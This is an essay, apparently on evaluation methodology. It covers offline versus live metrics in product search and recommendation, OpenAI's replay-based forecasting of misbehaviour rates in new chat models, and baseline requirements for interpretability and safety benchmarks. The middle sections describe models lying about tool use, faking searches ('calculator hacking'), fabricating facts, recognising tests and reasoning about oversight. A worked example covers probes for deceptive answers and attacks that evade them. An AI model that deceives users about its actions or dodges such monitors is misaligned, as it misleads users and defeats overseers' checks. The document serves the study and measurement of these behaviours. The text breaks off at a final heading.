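In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (2023), Wang, Gao and colleagues at Amazon compared 114 pairs of product search ranking models by interleaving, which merges two models' results into one list and records which model's results shoppers buy. Every shopper sees results from both models, so interleaving needs far fewer shoppers than an A/B test. The researchers counted the units bought over billions of searches, then scored the same models offline on about two million recent searches, using 36 versions of two metrics.

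The table shows how often the model with more sales also had the higher nDCG over the first ten results. The last column shows how many of all possible pairs of the 113 models had a statistically significant difference in nDCG.

| What counts as relevance | Agreement on all 114 pairs | Agreement on 101 pairs with a significant live difference | Pairs told apart offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purchase | 94% | 97% | 99.0% |
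| The estimated probability of a purchase | 73–75% | 77–78% | 99.1–99.4% |

With actual purchases as labels, nDCG agreed with the live result for 98 of the 101 pairs with a significant live difference. It also agreed for nine of the other 13, where the live result may have been due to chance.

Tests that used purchase probabilities as labels favored the wrong model about a quarter of the time. These labels look like the better ones because the researchers corrected them for shoppers' tendency to buy more from the top of a list. They also distinguished slightly more pairs of models, so here too a test with little noise measured the wrong thing.

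Amazon's task also suited offline testing. The labels recorded past purchases and the live test counted new ones, so both measured much the same behaviour.

Netflix has a harder task because it wants subscribers to stay satisfied for years, but its offline data record short-term behaviour such as plays. In *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021), Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues report that large offline gains from deep learning at Netflix sometimes disappeared in A/B tests and, in rare cases, turned into losses. They don't give the number of tests, so we can't compare Netflix's agreement rate with Amazon's.

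Part of Netflix's explanation is that a powerful model can exploit a flawed target. A simple model trained to predict plays may also happen to recommend films that satisfy people. A more powerful model predicts plays more accurately, including plays that do nothing for long-term satisfaction. Researchers may therefore need to recheck an offline metric that worked for weaker models when they adopt a stronger one. Netflix revised its offline metrics over a series of A/B tests, and deep learning eventually brought large improvements offline and online.

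Another part of the explanation is that recorded behaviour depends on what the old system chose to show. Gruson and colleagues tried to correct for this at Spotify. They had A/B results for 12 playlist recommenders, measured by how often someone who saw a playlist played a track from it for at least 30 seconds. To predict these results from the logs of Spotify's existing system, they gave more weight to playlists that the new recommender was more likely to show:

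$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\cdot\min\left(\lambda,\ \frac{\pi_i}{\mu_i}\right)$$

Here *r* is 1 if the user played the playlist and 0 otherwise, *μ* is the probability that the old system would show it, and *π* is the probability that the new one would. If the old system had a 0.1% chance of showing a playlist and the new one has a 50% chance, a single play gets a weight of 500. A few such plays can dominate the estimate, so *λ* caps the weight.

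With weights capped at 100, Kendall's tau between the offline and live rankings was only 0.33, so they ordered a third of the pairs differently. The formula put the fourth-worst recommender first, and most of the differences looked statistically significant. With a cap of 100,000 and a correction that divides by the average weight, tau rose to 0.64 and the two best recommenders took the top two places. Gruson and colleagues could tell which settings worked only because they had the A/B results, so a company with only the logs might have chosen the bad ones.

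Dividing by the best possible score, as nDCG does, can also put systems in the wrong order. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) gives an example with two users and two recommenders that each show one item.

| Recommender | Value to first user | Value to second user | Average DCG | Average nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
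| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| B | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The best available item is worth 1 to the first user and 2.5 to the second. Recommender A therefore gets an nDCG of 1 for the first user and 0.4 for the second, while B gets 0 and 1. B provides more value in total but has the lower nDCG, because normalising gives both users equal weight even though the second had more to gain. (Jeunen and colleagues' own table divides by the combined value of both items, which gives 0.64 and 0.36 and the same reversal.)

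They also compared both metrics with a live experiment on a short-video platform with more than 40 million users. For each day over about a week, they calculated the offline scores and the average number of positive reactions, such as likes, per session. DCG, corrected for how far users scroll, correlated with the live figures at 0.17 to 0.98, depending on the feed, the type of reaction and the recommender. The correlations for nDCG were all negative, from −0.32 to −0.93. A likely reason is that a long session offers more chances for a like, which raises DCG, but also more ways to depart from the ideal order, which lowers nDCG. All these correlations are imprecise because they use only one value per day.

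DCG and nDCG were much better at choosing between two systems. In 20 comparisons of a new recommender with the old one, covering five days and four types of reaction, the one that did better with live users always scored higher on both metrics. Amazon's nDCG results are therefore compatible with these. Comparing two systems on the same searches is a reasonable use of nDCG, but a rise in nDCG from one week to the next doesn't show that users are getting more of what they want.

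Researchers without a live service can't test which offline metric ranks systems correctly. When Jeunen and colleagues scored 192 recommenders on public film ratings, DCG and nDCG ordered roughly a quarter of the recommender pairs differently, and there was no live test to show which order was right.

Outsiders also have to take companies' live results on trust. Hidasi and Czapp (2023) point out in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* that nobody outside a company can check how it set up an A/B test or repeat the test, because the recommender is proprietary. The results from Amazon, Netflix, Spotify and the video platform all come from company researchers writing about their own systems.

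### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* come from a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message. The part that remains is the conversation prefix.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search these replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
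4. Have GPT-5 Thinking, acting as a grader, check each reply for every known type. The share of replies in which it finds a given type is the forecast for that type.
5. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed. Simulating several turns instead of one didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI says in its announcement that the method could forecast any property of a deployed model, not only misbehaviour.

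The main test used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were types of dishonesty, such as lying about tool use.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations in the second and third weeks after the release.

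One baseline was "Challenging Prompts", an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other was the forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the nine categories that both methods covered, the researchers tested whether each method could predict if rates would rise or fall across three successive releases. Thirteen rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%).

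That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model scored perfectly, so the test predicted no change. On the other ten rates, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. The real changes in extremism may also be partly due to chance. The rate fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but in samples of about 200,000 conversations, that is a fall from about four cases to two.

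Forecasters also can't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16.

The trivial forecast was harder to beat. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Trivial forecast (GPT-5.2's rate) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
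| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error in the study.

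To compare the forecasts overall, the researchers used a score that is lower when a forecast makes the observed number of cases less surprising:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

*N* is the number of replies, *K* is the number with the misbehaviour, and *p* is the forecast rate. The simulation scored better than the trivial forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The statistical test did not support the claim that the simulation was better (p-value = 0.66).

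With so few categories, this average depends heavily on the common ones. The simulation would have come out ahead without the category for fabricated facts, and much further behind without the one for lying about tools. It beat the trivial forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. That is useful to a company that mainly wants warning of large changes, though it will also get false warnings about rates that stay the same.

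The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in their calculation of this baseline's forecasts. Correcting it made the baseline stronger, and they no longer describe the result as confirming their registered hypothesis. They also corrected a wrongly copied GPT-5.2 rate that had made the trivial forecast look worse. Both mistakes had weakened a baseline, as in the search and recommender papers, but here the team found them and published the less favourable figures.

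To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages then came from the right period, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live service. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed this software but have not yet published new forecasts and outcomes to show that the fix worked.

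The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that their auditor would have detected it in a simulation before the release. They already knew about the behaviour by then, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the auditor would detect the next unexpected misbehaviour.

### Realistic conversations and simulated tools

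Replaying conversations largely avoids models recognising a test. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. They also used a monitor to search the model's reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its work is overseen.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Traditional evaluations |
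|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Its reasoning mentions a safety test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (safety evaluations only) |
| Its reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. But in this check, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. A new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the check doesn't show whether the new model would detect this.

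Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and programs outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live tools could cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff.

The researchers gave a judge built on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulating model was also GPT-5.4, so it may have made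 mistakes that the judge was unlikely to notice. The study also includes forecasts of misbehaviour by GPT-5.5 in these sessions, but not the outcomes.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders can replay ChatGPT conversations only if they are public. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work on OpenAI's simulations, tested this approach in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of 19 types of misbehaviour with those in real use.

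The forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* were rough but informative. About 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. For three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

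Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on the eight misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since someone who reads only the reply may not be able to tell that the model had doubts.

WildChat did badly on six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with an average factor of 3.6 across the misalignment categories, which include all six, unless they averaged the errors differently for the two figures. The weakness itself is easy to explain, since two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a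 greeting. People in 2023 rarely gave a chatbot the long tasks that agents do now.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published ranking made with Petri, the tool from which the UK AI Security Institute had started, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

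They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Unlike the forecasts for OpenAI's own models, this ranking can't be checked against real misbehaviour rates, because companies don't share their users' conversations with each other. An outsider using WildChat also depends on OpenAI's private data to know how large the errors are.

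### Why an A/B test is harder for safety

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so a live test needs a very large sample to detect a change in it. The usual formula for the number of users or conversations needed in each arm of an A/B test is

$$n=\frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p₁* is the rate with the old version and *p₂* the rate with the new one. The two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. They give the test a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

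Suppose a new search engine raises the share of users who click on a result from 10% to 10.5%. To detect this increase with 80% power at a two-sided 5% significance level, the company needs 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0940) / 0.005², or about 58,000 users per arm. If a new chatbot raises the rate of some harm from 10 to 15 per 100,000 conversations, the same test needs 7.85 × (0.00010 + 0.00015) / 0.00005², or about 785,000 conversations per arm.

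| Change to detect | Relative increase | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, from 10% to 10.5% | 5% | 58,000 |
| Harm, from 10 to 15 per 100,000 | 50% | 785,000 |
| Harm, from 10 to 10.5 per 100,000 | 5% | 64 million |
| Harm, from 1 to 2 per 10 million | 100% | 235 million |

OpenAI's samples of about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and 200,000 for GPT-5.2 are too small to detect even the 50% increase reliably. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, which they aren't if a few users account for many of the harmful ones.

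Grader mistakes further increase the number of conversations needed. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it adds about ten false cases per 100,000. An increase from 10 to 15 then looks like one from 20 to 25, and the company needs about 1.4 million conversations per arm. Clicks are less affected because a server can record them directly.

Replaying conversations doesn't make rare harms easier to find. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI's researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate, much as Gruson and colleagues reweighted Spotify's logs. They add that this won't help if the danger comes from a new ability that was never used in the old conversations.

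Some harms are also too serious to risk on users. A shopper who gets a bad ranking loses a little time, and Amazon can end the experiment. A company that suspects its new model encourages suicide can't reasonably test it on half its users. Replaying avoids this risk because no user sees the replies, but it lacks random assignment, the main strength of an A/B test. OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's conversations from December and January with GPT-5.4's from March, and users' habits and the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may have changed in between. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between models.

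If a company withholds a model because of an alarming forecast, the forecast can't be checked, because nobody learns how the model would have behaved after release. The published comparisons therefore cover only models that OpenAI thought safe enough to release, and the method may be more or less accurate for others.

Finally, the developer grades itself. OpenAI chose the categories, built the grader and holds the conversations. Amazon also studied its own products, but it has a strong reason to find errors in its offline metric, because it loses sales if the metric picks the wrong ranking model. A developer whose grader misses harmful replies reports a better safety record, and other people may be harmed. Publicly registering forecasts reduces this problem because outsiders can see whether a company has left out a bad result, but it doesn't let them check whether the grader labelled the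 replies correctly.

### Whether usage data can support claims about alignment

In May 2026 Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argued that neither benchmarks nor the usual live measurements show whether a deployed system is aligned. They write a system's behaviour as

$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it, such as instructions and tools, and *C* is the setting, including who uses it and who supervises it. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes it ask about allergies and current medication first. A test of the model alone can't tell the two systems apart, although one is much safer.

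They also ran a small experiment with 180 conversations, three models and four sets of instructions. Human coders, who didn't know which instructions a model had received, scored it from 0 to 2 on how well it helped users check its answers. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. Each combination of model and instructions had only about 15 conversations, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, the result shows that the effect of the instructions (*S*) can depend on the model (*M*), so testing them with one model doesn't show what they will do with another.

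Vishwarupe and colleagues address the objection that companies already observe *M*, *S* and *C* together, through A/B tests and telemetry (the usage data that a live service records). They reply that clicks, return visits and completed tasks show whether a system meets the company's goals, but not whether users can check its output or who has to notice and repair its mistakes. A chatbot that confidently invents facts might do well on all of these measures if its users never find out.

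This objection is convincing for clicks and return visits, but less so for the rates in OpenAI's study. A grader that reads real conversations can count invented facts whether or not the user noticed them or came back. It could also rate how well a response helps the user check it. It can't detect what people do after the conversation ends, such as whether a patient took the wrong dose. The objection therefore applies more to what companies usually measure than to all evidence from real use.

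Vishwarupe and colleagues accept a stronger form of the objection, that the field should standardise what practitioners already do. They propose that anyone making a claim about alignment should report the model, instructions and setting used to get the evidence, and the deployed systems the claim covers.

To standardise misbehaviour rates, companies would need a common form, but they would first have to agree on what to count, because, as Sheahan and Carroll note, they draw the line around permitted content in different places. They would also need conversations that everyone can use. WildChat could serve for ordinary chat, but no public set has yet worked for agents. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies help build newer public sets from conversations people agree to share, and check those sets against private data. An independent body could then run the same grader on every company's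 models, though it would still need the companies' real rates to know how far to trust the results.

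## Which baselines interpretability and safety benchmarks should require

An independent body that tested every company's models, or every research group's tools, would have to decide what to compare them with. When authors make that decision, some choose weak baselines. A mandatory-baseline rule takes away that choice by requiring authors to report every result beside baselines that the benchmark or conference specifies. The rule helps only if the baselines fit the authors' claims, and those that come with today's interpretability benchmarks fit some claims much better than others.

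### What existing benchmarks supply

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests methods for locating things inside a language model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, divide it into two tracks. In the first, a method has to find the circuit that a model uses for a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The testers leave the proposed circuit alone, replace the activations everywhere else with those from a different sentence, and measure how much of the model's normal behaviour survives:

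$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* measures how much more weight the model gives one answer than another, *C* is the circuit, *N* is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every activation replaced. A circuit that behaves just like the whole model has an *f* of 1. The testers calculate *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One of MIB's two scores is the average distance between *f* and 1, so a lower score is better.

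As a null control, the researchers made random circuits by giving every connection a random importance. These scored between 0.68 and 0.75, where lower is better. The best method overall, which estimates each connection's importance from the model's gradients, scored between 0.00 and 0.22, clearly better than random. Another method looks for connections between parts with similar activations, but doesn't test them by changing anything in the model. On the sentence task it scored 0.68 with a Gemma model, where random circuits scored 0.69, and 0.84 with a Llama model, where they scored 0.74. Without the random circuits' scores, a reader couldn't tell that this method did little or no better than random.

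In the second track, a method has to find where a model stores one piece of information. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a method has found where the model stores the carried one, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

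MIB's baselines for this track include single neurons, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains new directions for each piece of information. The crudest baseline copies all the activations at a given point in the model. In a multiple-choice task, copying everything transferred the answer every time at Gemma's best layer, so a near-perfect score there doesn't show that a method has isolated anything. When the information being swapped was the position of the right answer, SAE features succeeded in 57% of swaps at their best layer, compared with 69% for copying everything and 96% for DAS. SAE features did slightly better than copying everything when averaged over layers, but Mueller and colleagues conclude that these features are no better than single neurons.

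All of these baselines are white-box, which makes sense for MIB because nobody can find a circuit by prompting. But it also means a method can come first in MIB without being useful for anything else.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) uses a different set of baselines. Every chart includes principal component analysis, an old method that, like sparse autoencoders (SAEs), breaks activations into directions. Some tests also include single neurons or single raw activations. The RAVEL test adds a supervised method, whose score of 0.87 shows how much room SAEs have to improve. The paper reports that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks.

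Some of these baselines are very weak. A classifier that used one raw activation from Gemma's middle layer had an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE beat it. In a similar test by Korznikov and colleagues, even an SAE with a random decoder scored 0.69, so beating 0.65 doesn't show that an SAE has learned much.

The most useful control is in an appendix to SAEBench, which compares SAEs trained on a language model with random weights to SAEs trained on the finished model. An ordinary probe classified texts with 84% accuracy from the untrained model's activations and 94% from the finished model's, so most of the probe's success didn't depend on anything the model had learned. On targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the SAEs from the untrained model scored higher. SAEBench cautions against treating this as a fault in TPP, because the classifiers started from different accuracies on the two models.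 But that difference doesn't explain Chanin's finding the following year that TPP scores also fell as SAEs trained for longer, so the control may have been an early sign of a problem with TPP.

Neither benchmark compares its methods with prompting or fine-tuning. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. Their checklist for researchers includes naming a problem and the people who would act on the findings, proposing a concrete action, testing it in a realistic setting, and checking whether the method surpasses standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning.

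This is good advice for choosing research projects, but conferences shouldn't make it a condition for publication. If authors must beat prompting to get published, they benefit from prompting badly. The same incentive led to weak baselines in search and recommendation. Requiring authors to report the baseline, whether or not they beat it, weakens that incentive, but only if reviewers accept papers whose methods lose to it.

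### Which comparison each claim needs

No single baseline can test every claim, so a rule should depend on what the authors say they have shown.

| Claim | Required comparison | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The method found something the model had learned | Null control | Running the method again on randomised parts |
| The method is useful for a task | Cheapest existing method for that task | Usually small |
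| Access to the model's internals helps | Black-box baseline with the same information and budget | Language model calls, and agreeing on what counts as equal |
| A forecast predicts misbehaviour | The previous version's rate | Almost nothing for the company, but outsiders lack the data |
| A model behaves safely | A program that always gives the same answer, and the models' capability scores | Almost nothing |
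| A defence works | Attacks designed for that defence | Skilled work that starts afresh for each defence |

Null controls matter more as methods become more flexible. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a contest that used MIB. One team entered the second track, and its two methods did considerably better than DAS. In a Llama model, the average success rate rose from 58% to 70% when the target was the country a city belongs to.

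One of the two methods adds a small neural network while it learns where to look. Arad and colleagues warn that this network may compute the country itself, in which case the method would "find" information that the language model doesn't represent in that form. They ask for more controls. One possible control is to have the method look for something made up, such as a random label for each city. If it finds these labels nearly as often as it finds countries, its success with countries is weak evidence about the language model.

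Researchers who have labelled examples can nearly always run the existing method that needs the fewest resources. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger, one of MIB's two lead authors, argues that anyone who can specify a concept well enough to pick out an SAE feature already has the data to train something better for that concept. Geiger also wants researchers who work on steering to compare it with fine-tuning and prompting, and had not yet seen a setting where steering was the best choice. Geiger suggested trying a system whose prompt already contains a thousand instructions, some of which steering could replace. If researchers named a setting like this, others would also know which prompting baseline to run.

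A simple method may be less accurate than the new one, or more accurate but slower. Papers should therefore report the time and resources each method needs, including those spent labelling examples, beside its score.

Equal information is harder to define for a black-box baseline. In Pando, for example, the simple voting program knew the form of the hidden rules in advance. A benchmark should list the labelled examples, questions to the model, computing time and hints about what to look for that each side receives. It should also report results for an investigator who has both the black-box methods and the white-box tool, because real auditors can use both and mostly need to know what the tool adds. The baseline should use a current language model, because almost any tool would look good against one from 2024.

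Every table of forecasts should include the previous model version's rate, since OpenAI's simulation had trouble beating it. For a new kind of model, which has no previous version, the average for the company's other models could replace it.

Unlike the other comparisons, adaptive attacks must be designed for each defence, so nobody can prepare them in advance. Rival defences in the same table should face adaptive attacks too. Otherwise, a new defence tested only against standard attacks could look better than an old one that experts have spent years trying to break.

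### Tuning, noise and review dates

Whatever a paper claims, benchmarks should also require equal tuning of the method and its baselines, because unequal effort can create a gap between two identical methods. Suppose randomly chosen settings give a method normally distributed scores with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of 50 settings will then score about 84.5 on average. Researchers who try 50 settings for their own method and one for an identical baseline would report an average lead of about 4.5 points. Trying ten settings for the baseline would cut that lead to about 1.4 points, so a rule can remove most of the gap without requiring exactly equal tuning.

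Giving each method equal computing time is a better standard than giving each an equal number of trials, because a trial can take more computing for one method than for another. In SAEBench, the supervised method for RAVEL made ten passes through its training data, while the step that selects SAE features made two, because the supervised method had more to learn. Authors should also report the range of settings they searched.

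Second, the benchmark's organisers should print a noise threshold beside each measure, such as the smallest reliable differences that Chanin calculated for SAEBench. By its developers' timings, the full SAEBench suite takes about 110 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, after some preparation, so five repeats would take about nine hours per SAE. The organisers can do this once for a few typical SAEs and save everyone else the work.

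A threshold is less useful if authors can choose the measure after seeing the results. When Chanin compared similar SAEs, the one-feature and ten-feature versions of the same probing test tended to rank them in opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.4. An author with both sets of results could report whichever version ranked the new SAE first. Geiger suggests that researchers register their criteria for success in advance, which would prevent this.

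The third rule is to schedule a review of the required baselines, since they become outdated. Within a year, a new method beat DAS, MIB's best baseline for the second track. If the new method passes a null control, later authors should have to compare their work with it instead of with DAS.

Researchers may also design their methods around the required baselines. Both methods in the second track of the MIB contest were extensions of DAS. This may be normal progress, but it could also lead researchers to keep improving one family of methods on the same few tasks. MIB's private test set gives some protection because its sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones, so a method fitted only to the public sentences should do worse on it. It doesn't protect against methods that work only on these tasks, so the organisers should replace some tasks at each review.

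Reviews are easier if the organisers keep working code for each method. Entrants in MIB's first track upload the circuits they found, or an importance score for each connection. The organisers can test these circuits on new sentences, but a circuit found in one model can't be used in another. MIB's models include GPT-2, from 2019, and Llama 3.1, from 2024. If the organisers replaced these with current models, they or the entrants would have to run every method again.

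### A worked example

Suppose a research group trains a new kind of probe to detect deceptive answers. The test set has 1,000 answers from one model, which was told to mislead the user in half of the cases. The probe classifies 90% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The numbers in this example are invented.

The group's draft paper compares the probe only with an older probe run on its default settings. The table adds the required comparisons one at a time.

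| Comparison | New probe | Comparison's score | New probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older probe, default settings | 90% | 74% | 16 points |
| Null control: new probe on a copy of the model with random weights | 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| Word counts | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Older probe, tuned for as long as the new one | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Language model that reads each conversation | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
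| Same language model, after attacks designed for each detector | 70% | 77% | −7 points |

The null control shows that a probe can do well without using anything the model has learned, probably because misleading answers use different words from honest ones. The new probe still scores 11 points higher on the real model than on the control, so it is using something the model learned in training. That might be a representation of deception or just a better representation of the words.

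The lead over the language model is small enough to be chance. Both detectors classified the same answers, so the uncertainty depends on the answers that only one of them got right:

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose only the probe was right on 70 answers (*b*), and only the language model on 50 (*c*). With *n* equal to 1,000, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a lead has to exceed 2.1 points (1.96 standard errors) before it is unlikely to be chance. The probe's lead is 2.0 points, so the group can't conclude that the probe is more accurate than a language model that reads the text.

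The probe may still be useful, because the two detectors made different mistakes. At least one of them was right on 950 of the 1,000 answers, so a system that used both might beat either one alone. A paper that reported only the two separate scores would not show this.

Cost also changes the comparison. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, 1,000 of which contain a deceptive answer, and the language model costs 10,000 times as much per conversation as the probe. For the price of running the probe on every conversation, the language model could read only 100, which would probably include no deceptive ones. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both deceptive and honest conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 deceptive ones. It would also flag 99,900 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The company could run the probe first and have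 the language model read only the conversations it flags.

Even that use depends on the last row of the table. If people try to make the model deceive others without setting off the probe, a filter that works 90% of the time in a fixed test may miss far more deception once deployed.

The group began with a 16-point lead over an old probe. After the required comparisons, it can claim that its probe uses something the model learned and roughly matches a much more expensive method when nobody is trying to evade detection. The comparisons don't support the claim that looking inside the model reveals deception a careful reader would miss.

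### Who should run the baselines

Authors know their own methods best, but weak baselines make those methods look better. If a benchmark's organisers run the baselines instead, every author can use the same scores without repeating the work. But organisers have limited time too. Mueller and colleagues ran MIB's baselines themselves and say they didn't search exhaustively for the best settings in the second track.

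Organisers can also have a stake in the result. Geiger helped to invent DAS, which won that track in MIB's original comparison. Arad and Belinkov helped to organise the later contest and were also on one of the teams in the first track. There is no sign that this distorted either result. DAS had a natural advantage because it was the only method that learned its directions from the kind of swaps that MIB scores. But readers of a benchmark should know who invented the baselines as well as the new method.

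Organisers should therefore let anyone who finds better settings for a baseline submit them. The Netflix Prize showed how much a simple method can gain when many people have a reason to tune it. The organisers would check the submitted settings on private test data and publish the better score. If a new method then loses its lead, its author could tune it further.

Few researchers work to improve prompting baselines, because nobody's reputation depends on them. AI agents can do some of this work instead, as they did for Pando and CHIVE. Benchmark organisers could give an agent the same number of hours on every required baseline and publish the code it produces.

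Search researchers already have software that makes some of this routine. *SuiteEval* (Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2026) describes a program that runs a search engine on every dataset in a benchmark suite, applies the official measures, and tests whether the engine's results differ significantly from a baseline's. The program also reuses and deletes large files, which in one test cut the disk space for tuning BM25 on a large suite from about 23 gigabytes to 5. The user still chooses the baseline and can choose a weak one. A version for interpretability could come with a fixed list of baselines.

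Shared scores and software partly answer the objection that small groups lack the resources to run the required comparisons. Limited resources are a real problem. MIB's main results for the first track cover 11 combinations of model and task. In the contest, one team submitted results for nine of them and the other two teams for three each. Arad and colleagues say that the gaps may reflect limits on memory, running time or access to hardware rather than how much computation the methods inherently need.

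A group that can't run everything should be free to test fewer models and make a narrower claim. Readers should then compare methods only on the tasks both were tested on, because an average over three easy tasks can look better than an average over eleven. Organisers could also release ready-made null controls. Otherwise each group that works on SAEs also has to train a partly random one, which takes about as much compute as training the real one.

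### Which papers the rules should cover

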